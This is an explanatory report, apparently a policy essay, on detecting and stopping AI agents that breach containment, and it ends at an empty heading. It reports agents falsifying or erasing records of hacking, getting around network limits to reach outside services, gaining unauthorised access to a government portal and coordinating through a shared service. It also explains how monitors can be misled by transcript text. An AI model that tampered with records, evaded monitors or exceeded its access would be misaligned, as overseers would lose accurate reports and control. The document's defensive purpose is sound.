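This figure does not measure how often agents in general falsify their records, because these agents had all used the unauthorised message board and mistakenly believed that a scorer would check their methods, which gave them an unusual reason to tamper. Even for this group, 7 per cent may be too low, since an investigator is less likely to notice a good forgery than a clumsy one.

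The result still matters for monitoring, because rewarding an agent based on its transcript gives it a reason to produce one that looks right. The operator can check the transcript against outside records from the host or the network.

In October, researchers described agents that erased records of their hacking attempts or made them inaccessible, according to The Indian Express.

A chain of thought can become less useful even if the model does not deliberately falsify it. The model may do part of its work without writing it down, or write in a way that people and other models find hard to interpret. OpenAI reported lower "monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that a reader is less able to detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought. The Astra agent's deliberation about the monitor shows that its reasoning can still be revealing, but one readable case does not show how much the model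 leaves out.

Training can make a model's forbidden plans harder to detect. If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions such a plan, the model may learn to stop mentioning these plans but still carry them out. In their practices for recovering from an incident, the US agencies call on developers to avoid methods that make future adverse activity harder to detect, according to National Law Review.

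### Key Practices 3 and 4

Practices 3 and 4 make up the detection stage of the US agencies' guidance. In National Law Review's summary, they ask operators to do five things:

1. Define the intended security boundary and scope of action for each agent.
2. Monitor the model, harness, host and network, including the agents' trajectories, reasoning and outputs.
3. Prevent agents from accessing or interfering with monitoring processes and logs.
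4. Place canaries to detect agents that have got out of their intended boundaries.
5. Attack the monitors to test them, and treat the model outputs they examine as possible attacks on the monitors.

The practices accept the agent's own reasoning as evidence but also call for records the agent does not write. The third item comes close to defining out-of-band monitoring in terms of reach. The practices leave operators to decide how many independent records they need and what to do when the records disagree.

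Canaries are decoys, such as a fake customer file or a password that no task requires. For the export-button agent, the company could put an unused credential on the database server, which the agent has no reason to access. The identity provider would raise an alert if anyone tried to log in with it. Touching a canary is much easier to interpret than most other actions because there is no permitted reason to do it. But the absence of alerts is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since an agent can do a lot of damage without coming across a canary, and a capable agent may recognise one and leave it alone.

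The warning about attacks on monitors applies Garfinkel and Rosenblum's idea of tainted data to language models. Even a well-isolated monitor has to read data from the agent, and the agent can use that data to attack it. If the monitor is a language model, a transcript might contain text that leads it to overlook a dangerous action. Conventional software can also fail on malformed data. The operator should give the monitor only the tools and permissions it needs to read the evidence and raise an alert, to limit what an agent can gain by misleading it.

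The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies want operators to test monitors with both people and AI systems, and to have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor stops working or somebody tampers with it. The shutdown policy is part of the guidance's response stage, but detection also depends on it, because without it an agent that disables its monitor can continue unobserved. If the policy is enforced automatically, the run ends when the monitor is disabled.

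Practice 3.2 lists four layers, and the Mitiga executive objects that identity is missing. The objection is reasonable because an agent with a valid login can act on a company's cloud services while leaving little trace on its own host, and the network record may show only an approved destination. A containment standard could add identity providers and receiving systems to the list without changing the rest of the practice.

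ASD's guidance for tests uses different terms, which could confuse anyone combining the documents. It includes monitoring in the "AI testing harness", along with tools, controls and supporting infrastructure. An engineer who took this literally might put the monitor in the same software that carries out the agent's actions. The guidance does not require that, and it warns organisations against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. But a standard should state explicitly that the monitor needs its own accounts and storage, whatever terms it uses.

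### Should outside monitoring replace inside monitoring?

There is a reasonable case for no longer using records that agents write. Agents have falsified some of them, new models may reveal less in their reasoning, and the text of a transcript could mislead the monitor reading it. An operator could instead rely on gateways, identity providers and receiving systems, and investigate whenever an agent crosses a defined limit. This would also avoid the work of interpreting transcripts that run to millions of tokens.

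The 2026 incidents give this argument some support. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June and 19 July concerned network probing and unusual account activity, and AISI noticed its incident because of unusual data transfers. The agents' transcripts were most useful later, when investigators wanted to know why the agents had acted. However, the public accounts do not establish how thoroughly anyone was reading the agents' reasoning during the runs, so this pattern may reflect what people were monitoring.

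Outside monitoring also leaves out too much. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that conventional monitoring of networks, computers and identities may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised agent actions. ExecutiveGov reports that they made records of the agent's reasoning ("reasoning-layer telemetry") a technical priority. These are participants' views, not measurements of how many incidents each method detects. Still, the message board is a good example of activity that ordinary traffic records could easily miss.

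The agent's reasoning may also give an earlier warning. A model can write that it intends to send a file before it does so, whereas the gateway has nothing to record until the transfer starts. After an incident, the original reasoning may be lost if nobody kept it, because a model can act differently under similar conditions and an operator may be unable to reproduce what happened. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering updating its log-management guidance to cover AI telemetry and forensic evidence.

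The better policy is to keep both kinds of record and trust them to different degrees. When an agent writes that an action is probably unauthorised, the operator should investigate, and the admission can be enough to pause the run, because a false alarm does relatively little harm. When the agent writes that it has left the monitor in place, the operator should check the monitor and never clear the run on the agent's assurance alone.

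The same caution applies when a second model reads the transcript and finds nothing wrong. It may share the first model's blind spots, particularly if both come from the same developer. According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend that in investigations, people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them. Operators could also do this in routine monitoring, but a model from another family would still be reading the same text. An outside record is a stronger check because its errors have a different source.

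Part of the conflict between view and isolation also disappears if the software that carries out an action records it. In McCann's scheme, the checkpoint both checks each request and performs the approved action, so it can record who made the request, what they asked for and what the checkpoint did. Unlike a transcript, this record does not rely on the agent to report what happened. But it covers only actions that pass through the checkpoint, and if the checkpoint allows the agent to run a large program, the record may show little of what the program does.

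This suggests that a containment standard should require at least one record that the agent does not write and cannot alter for every action that could affect an outside system. It should also require a protected copy of the agent's own transcript. The operator should test the whole alert channel by triggering a harmless alarm and confirming that a person receives it. In OpenAI's first October case, testing only the sensor would have shown it working normally.

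## What changes when there are thousands of agents?

An operator can keep a protected record of every agent's actions and still miss a problem that is visible only in the combined records. Suppose each agent is allowed to send ten requests a minute to outside websites. If hundreds of agents pick the same website, they can overwhelm it even if each stays within its limit, and a monitor that examines one agent at a time would not detect the problem.

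### Three sums

The illustrative calculations below use the approximate group sizes from the Hugging Face incident, but the probabilities and rates are hypothetical.

Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a gap in its sandbox. If the agents work independently, the chance that none of them finds one is 0.999 to the power of 1,200, or about 30 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 70 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the operator would have to reduce each agent's chance to roughly one in 120,000.

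Those 1,200 agents also form 719,400 possible pairs (1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2). An operator can block every direct connection between agents and still link every pair by giving all the agents write access to one shared service. That takes only 1,200 connections, one per agent, and any agent that finds a gap can then share it with the other 1,199.

If 700 agents each send ten requests a minute to the same target, it receives 7,000 a minute. If the target can comfortably handle only 100, each agent's fair share is one request every seven minutes, and that share shrinks whenever the operator starts more agents. A fixed limit per agent can't adjust to this, so the operator needs a limit on total traffic to each destination. A gateway can enforce that limit if all the agents' traffic passes through it.

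### Copies of the same model

The 70 per cent figure assumes that the agents act independently, but agents that run on the same model have the same blind spots and often the same instructions. If all 1,200 agents behaved identically, the chance that any of them would find the gap would fall to 0.1 per cent, but if one found it, they all would. Correlation therefore makes failures rarer and much larger, while the average number of discoveries stays at 1.2.

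Real populations fall somewhere in between, because agents have different tasks and a model's output is partly random. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw in an agent's design can repeat across the whole population, which doesn't happen in a workforce of independently minded employees. They cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The study compared different models. Copies of one model probably agree more often, but the study did not measure how much more often.

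This matters most when agents check one another. If three copies of a model approve a change to a program, the operator may learn little more than from one approval. Agents also tend to move towards what looks like the majority view. Reid and colleagues suggest using different models and hiding the other agents' answers from each agent until it has given its own.

Mixing models has limits too. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed, without any agent having to persuade them directly. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

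Correlation does have one advantage. A fault in one copy probably exists in all of them, so operators who understand one failure well may be able to repair the whole population.

### What a population monitor would measure

A population monitor combines records from many agents and looks for patterns across them. Five signals would cover much of what an agent-by-agent monitor misses.

| Signal | What the monitor counts | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
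|---|---|---|---|
| Who communicates with whom | Contacts between agents, direct or through a service | Supposedly separate runs are connected | A coordinating agent and its assigned helpers |
| Shared writable state | Places where one agent writes and another reads | An improvised message board | A code store that a team of agents uses |
| Convergence on one outside target | The number of agents contacting an address and their total traffic | A joint attack or an accidental overload | A popular library has a new version |
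| Sudden fan-out | How many agents or addresses one agent reaches in a short time | One agent is directing others or starting copies | A planned job with many parts |
| Spending from a common budget | Total computing time, paid requests or money | The group is exhausting a shared resource | An unusually busy day |

The monitor can collect most of these signals without anyone reading the agents' messages. To track communication, it needs each message's sender, recipient, time and size. It can record only the contacts that occur, rather than examine all 719,400 pairs of agents.

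Shared state is harder to track because the agents may never contact one another. The monitor can list which agents write to and read from each shared location, then link each reader to the earlier writers. Normal usage depends on the service. A package store should have thousands of agents reading from it and none writing to it, so a single write would justify an alert.

A shared budget can run out even when no agent misbehaves. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever it helps with its task, so the pool runs out early and every task stalls, including those that needed few credits. They also cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a renewable resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although a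 sustainable strategy was available. Asking agents to be considerate is therefore a weak control. The service can instead enforce quotas and slow everyone down when total use passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the threshold secret so that agents cannot adapt to it.

Any of the five signals can cause false alarms on its own, but a combination is more informative. It is normal for two hundred agents working on export buttons to download the same library, but if two hundred agents with unrelated tasks contact one company's login page within ten minutes, shortly after reading the same file, that deserves immediate attention.

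### ARIA and its argument

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose a set of population-level controls for banks called ARIA. They work at Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, and say that the paper is not evidence that Santander uses such a system.

Their central argument is that local compliance does not add up to collective compliance, and they support it with a counterexample about loans. Each agent estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

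score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

Here λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the agent approves applicants who score at least 0.50. Two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60. One has a long credit history and an uncertainty of 0.1, so their score is 0.55 and the agent approves them. The other has a short history and an uncertainty of 0.4, so their score is 0.40 and the agent refuses them.

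The bank checks only whether each agent gives the same decision to applicants with the same score, and every agent passes. But if short credit histories are more common in one social group, that group gets fewer loans even when its members are just as creditworthy. The gap in approval rates can then exceed the bank's own limit without any agent failing its check.

The logic is sound but proves less than the paper's subject might suggest. A single agent making all the decisions would produce the same gap, so the example mainly shows the difference between checking decisions one by one and checking their total. The paper describes the result as deliberately modest and does not claim that every population will fail this way. It also lists a failure closer to containment, in which individually valid permissions can combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised. For example, one agent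 is allowed to read customer records, another is allowed to send email, and the first passes the records to the second.

### ARIA's limits and assumptions

Besides its rules for single agents, ARIA sets limits for the whole population, such as a maximum gap in approval rates. It also tracks which agents share data, tools or models, and which ones repeatedly come close to exceeding their authority. If the population drifts towards or past a limit, the bank can respond in steps: closer monitoring, less authority for the agents involved, sandboxing, and finally a controlled shutdown.

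One of the proposed measures, M₂, compares what the agents are doing with what the bank expected them to do:

M₂ = 1 − D ÷ log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It runs from 0 to log 2, so M₂ is 1 when the mix of actions matches the expected mix exactly and 0 when the two mixes share no actions. A fall in M₂ shows that the mix has changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

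The authors name the conditions under which all this should work:

- Complete mediation: every important action passes through a checkpoint that can refuse it.
- Measurable limits: the bank can express each collective rule as a statistic with a threshold.
- A fast enough response: the monitor is accurate and quick enough for the bank to reduce the agents' authority before serious harm occurs.

Complete mediation applies Anderson's requirement that the check must always be invoked to a whole population of agents. OpenAI's agents would have defeated it by passing messages through a service that nobody treated as a communication channel. Measurability depends on how the operator words the rule. "No more than 50 agents may contact one outside address in an hour" is easy to measure, but "agents must not conspire" is not.

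The paper's design hypothesis is that, under these conditions, ARIA will reduce how often, how long and how far a population exceeds its limits, compared with controls on single agents alone, but will also cause mistaken restrictions, delays and lost business. The paper says that a bank should narrow or reject the architecture where the conditions do not hold.

### What the simulations tested

Two simulations used simple decision rules in place of language models. The loan simulation had 200 automated decision-makers that grew more cautious in response to shared losses. With local checks alone, the gap in approval rates rose from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no decision-maker ever failed a check. With population-level controls, the gap stayed at 5.2 points, just above the limit of 5.

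However, the simulated controller could read the true gap directly and act without delay. The simulation therefore did not test whether a real bank could measure the gap or respond quickly.

The other simulation compared M₂ with a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. M₂ typically warned 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the simple count. The authors designed the drift so that harmless actions changed first, the pattern M₂ can detect early. They say the result does not show that M₂ is better in general.

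The simulation also poses a problem for containment because it counted a violation only when prohibited actions reached a tenth of the total. An operator whose agents must not break into other companies needs to know about the first attempt, but one agent among 1,200 hardly changes the overall mix of actions. A measure like M₂ could add to strict rules about single actions but not replace them.

The proposed field trials would compare M₂ with simpler ways of detecting change. They would include outside partners who are free to publish any result, because a bank that evaluates its own design has an interest in finding that it works.

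### How the Australian report differs

Reid and colleagues agree that several safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, but they organise their report for the Australian government around who can act. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls all the agents. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. In "open environments", agents interact with unfamiliar parties on the internet, and no authority covers them all.

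ARIA mainly concerns singular governance, since the bank can change or stop all the agents. Within that setting, it is more specific than Reid and colleagues' framework because it names statistics, thresholds and a sequence of responses that researchers could test. Reid and colleagues list possible controls for each failure and leave the choice to the organisation. Their framework is more useful for recognising when an operator's own controls are no longer enough.

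They also consulted industry representatives and found that, in mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. The main exceptions were coding products that start several worker agents to handle parts of a job. Agents could still interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and code, so an operator may have a multi-agent system without knowing it.

Both papers call for evidence about the whole system. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the system in a sandbox, starting with few agents and a narrow range of actions, and deliberately breaking parts of it to see whether the fault spreads. But the number of possible situations grows very rapidly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results. No realistic amount of testing can cover every situation, so the operator also needs population monitoring during real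 work.

### Identity and registers

A monitor can't tell which agents are communicating with each other if they all use the same login. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. The paper also distinguishes four kinds of identity.

| Kind of identity | What it identifies | For the export-button agent |
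|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | The model version, which thousands of other agents may also use |
| Agent | The configuration: instructions, tools and permissions | The company's bug-fixing set-up |
| Workload | One running process | The copy that started at 9.04 on a particular machine |
| Delegated | The authority that a person or organisation has passed on | The software manager's permission to submit one fix |

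An investigation usually needs all four. The model version shows which other agents may have the same flaw, the workload identity shows which copy acted, and the delegated identity leads to a person who can be held accountable for the action.

A register brings this information together. In de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues' minimum version of ARIA, the register records each agent's identity, version, owner, purpose, model history and place of use. Reid and colleagues add that identifiers should distinguish between individual running copies. To be reliable, the register has to be out of the agents' reach, and the system that launches agents should register each one before issuing it any credentials. The operator can then compare the register with the running processes. A process with no entry is either a mistake or an agent that nobody authorised.

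Anyone who copies a password can pose as its owner, and software can copy one easily. Some systems therefore check properties of the requesting process, such as which machine it runs on, before issuing a short-lived credential. Otsuka and colleagues emphasise that even these checks establish only which process is making a request. A correctly identified agent can still do something its operator never intended.

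### Tracing work that agents pass on

Delegation makes identity harder to manage. If the export-button agent starts a subagent to run the tests, the subagent should receive permission to run tests but not to submit the fix, and no further handover should add permissions.

When a user hands authority to an agent, existing login systems can issue a credential that names both. If that agent then starts another agent, the record of who authorized whom becomes unreliable. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard let every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the original person. Services also describe permissions in different terms, so software often can't check whether a handover has widened them.

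An agent can also get around its limits by asking a better-equipped agent to act for it, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at each sensitive action, not just at the start of a task, and never accepting another agent's request as proof of permission.

Subagents can outlive the agent that started them. If the operator stops only the export-button agent, its helpers may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues suggest that a shutdown signal should pass down the whole chain, that each agent should have a time limit in case the signal fails, and that the platform should cap how many subagents can run at once.

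### Agents that cross organisations

If the export-button agent asks a supplier's agent to correct a faulty library, the company's records end where the request leaves its network, and the supplier's begin where it arrives. Neither side can reconstruct the whole sequence if the correction causes damage. The supplier also has no particular reason to trust an identity the company issued.

Companies that work together regularly can agree on a shared identity system and a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company signs the entries for its own agents. Reid and colleagues note that a signature doesn't prove the recorded action took place, only that the company stands by the entry. A population monitor would also need data from all the participants, since each sees only its own agents.

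On the open internet, nobody can require every agent to carry an identity. Reid and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network with more than 1.5 million registered AI agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners. If those figures are roughly right, there were nearly 90 agents per owner. Per-account limits do little there, because someone who reaches the limit can register another agent. The number of accounts that endorse a tool or seller is also poor evidence of independent opinion.

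### When should agents be allowed to communicate?

Agents often have good reasons to communicate. They divide up large jobs, avoid repeating one another's work and pass on warnings. Forbidding communication, an obvious response to the message board, would block these uses too. Raftari accepts that communication is useful and not unsafe in itself. He sees the risk in communication that crosses between runs, persists, goes unaudited, or can transfer programs and privileges.

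Each of these conditions suggests a rule for a permitted channel:

- Only agents assigned to the same task can use it.
- The operator removes the agents' access to old messages when the task ends.
- A copy of every message goes to storage that the agents cannot alter.
- Messages cannot contain credentials or programs. Agents that need to exchange code use the code store, where tests and reviews apply.

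The operator can also replace free text with a form. An export-button agent might report the name of the file, the result of the test and whether it is stuck. Forms make messages easier to check and reduce misunderstandings, although they may leave no room for an unexpected but important warning. Agents could also hide signals in the choice or timing of permitted entries. If the operator keeps free text, another program can reword each message before delivery. According to Reid and colleagues, this blocks many hidden signals but not all.

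A complete ban on contact makes sense in some cases, such as between separate runs of an evaluation. These runs have no need to exchange anything, and their results mean little if they do, so any contact can trigger an automatic stop.

But even a perfect ban on messages would not prevent coordination. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software. The programs were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate, but they could react to one another's prices. A population monitor therefore has to watch what the agents do to the outside world as well as the channels between them.

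Agents also need a permitted way to report that they are blocked, ask for help or stop when a task is impossible, as Raftari recommends. If the agent that asked for a missing file in OpenAI's package store had been able to ask a person, it would have had less reason to leave a note for other agents.

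## Can a breach be noticed and stopped in time, and at what cost?

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was trying to find out who had written a blog post. Its search tool didn't turn up enough, so it got around the network limits and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised a highest-priority alert, which a person acknowledged three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours.

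A response to a breach has four stages. A monitor has to receive some signal of the activity. A person or a program then has to recognise the signal as a breach, decide what to do about it, and stop the activity. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the clock times from OpenAI's report:

| Stage | What happened on 20 September | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving and recognising | The agent reached the chatbot at 09:50, and the alert followed at 10:02 | 12 minutes |
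| Reaching a person | A reviewer acknowledged the alert at 10:05 | 3 minutes |
| Deciding and stopping | The run ended at 12:34 | 149 minutes |

About nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had seen the alert. OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected, leading to confusion" over whether it should have stopped, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff apparently doubted that the run needed to be stopped because it had not stopped automatically.

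Instant detection would have saved only 12 minutes in the September case, but in other cases most of the delay came before anyone noticed the breach. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity. A faster way of stopping agents would have made no difference during that time, because nobody knew about the breach.

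### How much does the monitor receive?

Monitoring coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor receives and examines. The best outside evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research, which each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They estimated that about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was "eligible" for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

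"Eligible" traffic is traffic that the system could have examined, so actual coverage may have been lower. Coverage may also have risen since, because the estimate concerns the system on and before 21 July and OpenAI was already expanding it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

OpenAI had earlier given a much more reassuring figure, saying that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic was outside monitoring coverage, mainly in custom-built or local set-ups, according to IT Brief Australia. Both figures could be right, since OpenAI was describing its internal coding agents and the evaluators were describing traffic from its more powerful models. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have badly misjudged the company's monitoring coverage. A coverage figure is of little use unless the operator also states which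 traffic it excludes.

A monitor can only catch breaches in the traffic it covers. If it recognises 90 per cent of the breaches it examines, and breaches are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, then with coverage of 75 to 94 per cent it catches 68 to 85 per cent of all breaches. The true figure could be lower, because unusual set-ups are the most likely to lack both a monitor and a well-tested sandbox.

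OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Since August, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra models, it also requires monitoring of every other use with tools.

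The timing of monitoring matters as much as its coverage. METR and Redwood advised OpenAI to check agents every few minutes or every few messages, rather than only when a task ends. If an agent breaks out ten minutes into a six-hour task, a monitor that reads the full transcript at the end will be almost six hours late.

### Forbidden actions that look like permitted ones

Agents are especially hard to monitor live during hacking tests. The operator has asked the agent to scan machines, guess passwords and exploit flaws, so a monitor that flags hacking will flag nearly everything the agent does, but ignoring hacking would mean missing a breach.

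A monitor needs information about who owns the target and what the task allows to distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one. Even a person can find this difficult. At Irregular, a fictional target shared its name with a real organisation, so a transcript could look entirely proper to someone who knew only the instructions. AISI's tests allowed internet access by design, so visiting an outside address was not suspicious in itself.

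Monitors that judge an agent's intentions have the same trouble outside hacking tests. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, warns that the company's monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. A flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions.

People can also misread an accurate signal. When OpenAI looked back after 20 September, it found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services. Mediafax reports that the monitoring had not given all of them the expected severity. Some were assessed as failed attempts to get out because the agent had not obtained the information it wanted. But the requests had gone out, and that contact is a breach of containment whether or not the agent gained anything from it.

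An operator can make breaches easier to recognize by putting the practice targets in a sealed network. Any connection to an address outside that network is then a violation, and a simple rule can detect it without interpreting the agent's intent. Operators who leave the internet open can't use that rule and have to rely on judgement.

### Six thousand alerts a day

Judgement produces false alarms, and it produces many of them when the population is large. The following example uses Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents, but the other numbers are invented.

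Suppose 30,000 agents each take 200 actions a day, or 6 million in total. If a monitor checks every action and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, a low error rate for a task that involves judgement, it will raise about 6,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 500 hours a day, which would require about 63 people working eight-hour shifts, every day of the week.

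Now suppose that one of the 6 million actions is a true breach and that the monitor has a 90 per cent chance of flagging it. The share of alerts that are real is then

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 6,000), or about 1 in 6,700.

A reviewer who handles 96 alerts a shift would see a real one about every 70 shifts on average. After weeks of correctly dismissing alerts, the reviewer may well dismiss the real one too. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that analysts in ordinary cybersecurity already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. It also cites a burnout rate of 71 per cent among these analysts.

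Breaches are so rare that even a somewhat better monitor would raise mostly false alerts. For one alert in ten to be real, the monitor could raise only about eight false alerts a day, or one for every 740,000 harmless actions. An operator could reach that rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more breaches.

### What tiered review changes

In tiered review, a quick check examines everything and passes only suspicious cases to a slower, more careful one. Suppose a second model reads each of the 6,000 alerts together with the agent's instructions and earlier actions, and that it clears 99 per cent of the false alarms but also 5 per cent of real breaches.

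| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts that reach people each day | 6,000 | 60 |
| Review time | 500 hours | 5 hours |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 6,700 | About 1 in 70 |
| Chance that the breach reaches a person | 90% | 86% |

One person could now do the work, but with a slightly higher chance of missing the breach. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the second model does not fail on the same kinds of cases as the first. Otherwise, it might wrongly clear far more than 5 per cent of the real breaches.

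Counting alerts by agent and reviewing only agents with three or more also helps. With the same error rate, an agent taking 200 harmless actions a day has roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off three or more false alerts. Across 30,000 agents, people would have to review about 34 a day. A breach of ten forbidden actions would almost certainly pass the threshold. In practice, more innocent agents would be flagged, since an agent with an odd but legitimate task tends to set off many alerts. The threshold also delays detection, and it would miss an agent that does all its damage in one step. An operator can use it for weak signals but should treat a touched canary or a connection to an unlisted address as urgent the first time.

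### Computing, storage and delayed work

Tiering reduces computing for the same reason it reduces review time. If a careful check uses 100 times as much computing as a quick one, running the quick check on all 6 million actions and the careful check on 6,000 of them takes about 1 per cent of the computing needed to run the careful check on everything. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used tiering to cut the extra computing for its "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's output for policy violations, from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent.

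Agents will probably cost more to monitor than that. OpenAI estimates that its system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the models it monitors, even though the system is already tiered. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity. That takes much more work than checking an answer. The 20 per cent applies only to monitored work, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing that is (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

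Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that it would be impractical for a bank to keep and process a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use. They recommend logging less detail and monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily, and they cite network engineers, who often record only one packet in a thousand. Monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily is sound, but logging less detail carries a risk. Sampling suits patterns in large volumes of traffic, and at that rate it would miss a single forbidden action 999 times out of 1,000.

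Storing text records is likely to cost less than searching them, protecting the private information in them and collecting them from several companies. If each of the 6 million daily actions left 50 kilobytes of text, 90 days of records would fill about 27 terabytes, which fits on a handful of disks. Images of whole machines and saved copies of models take far more space than text.

Delayed work is the drawback developers notice first. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and examined each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. A significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. It moved safety research to the new environments first because that work was meant to end the pause.

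### Deciding under uncertainty

Under OpenAI's August rules, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something concerning. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

This rule is useful because it requires a pause when responders are unsure. On 27 June, before the rule existed, responders had a correct diagnosis and still let the run continue. On 20 September, when the rule was a month old, it required a pause by about 10:32, but the run ended two hours later. A deadline that people have to enforce can slip when they disagree or assume that a machine has already acted.

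The obvious remedy is to let the monitor order the pause, but with thousands of false alarms this is practical only if each pause is small. In the illustration above, pausing one agent for half an hour after each of the 6,000 alerts would take up 3,000 of the population's 720,000 agent-hours a day, or about 0.4 per cent. If each alert paused a run of 1,000 agents, the pauses would total 3 million agent-hours a day, about four times as many as the population has.

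In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Phipps, an executive at JetStream Security, compares stopping a whole system to shutting down an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. JetStream sells a tool for stopping individual agents, but the calculation supports the comparison. To stop only part of a system, an operator has to know beforehand which parts it can separate. Saul (2026), who heads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised participants at NIST's May workshop to work out in advance what they could isolate without breaking production, and what doing nothing would cost.

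A pause also does less harm than a shutdown when the monitor is wrong. OpenAI built a monitor for a model that works on long tasks. It follows the whole trajectory, pauses the session when it finds signs that the model has crossed a boundary, and alerts the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. This suits a coding session, but after a suspected break-in at another company, someone who does not need the task finished should decide whether to continue.

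### Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room, which stops research jobs by refusing them further output from the model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job requests a unique ID from Control Room. A job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job wants output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
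3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a researcher or a monitor has ordered a stop, the engine refuses the request and all later ones.

The check does not depend on the agent or the job's own code obeying an instruction. OpenAI placed it where jobs obtain their output because all jobs do this through a few uniform routes, while researchers constantly write and change the jobs' code. The design resembles Anderson's reference monitor, and Anderson's first requirement applies to it, since a model running outside the system would escape the check. The company continually looks for such models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

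OpenAI says output can continue for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop. To handle the volume of requests, the system caches approvals and can rely on a recent one for a short time, so an order takes full effect only once old approvals expire. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to detect a breach and decide to stop the run. Even if Control Room had been in place on 20 September, the same confusion among staff could have delayed the stop almost as long. But a monitor can now send the order without waiting for a person. If it had done so when the alert came at 10:02, the run would have ended less than 13 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, instead of 164 minutes after.

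If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it returns. Because of this "fail-closed" design, an agent gains nothing by disabling the service, but a fault in that one service can halt research across the company. At the time of the announcement, the rule applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days.

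The evidence for all this comes from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results, no count of the jobs it has stopped and no figures for mistaken stops.

### What keeps going after a stop

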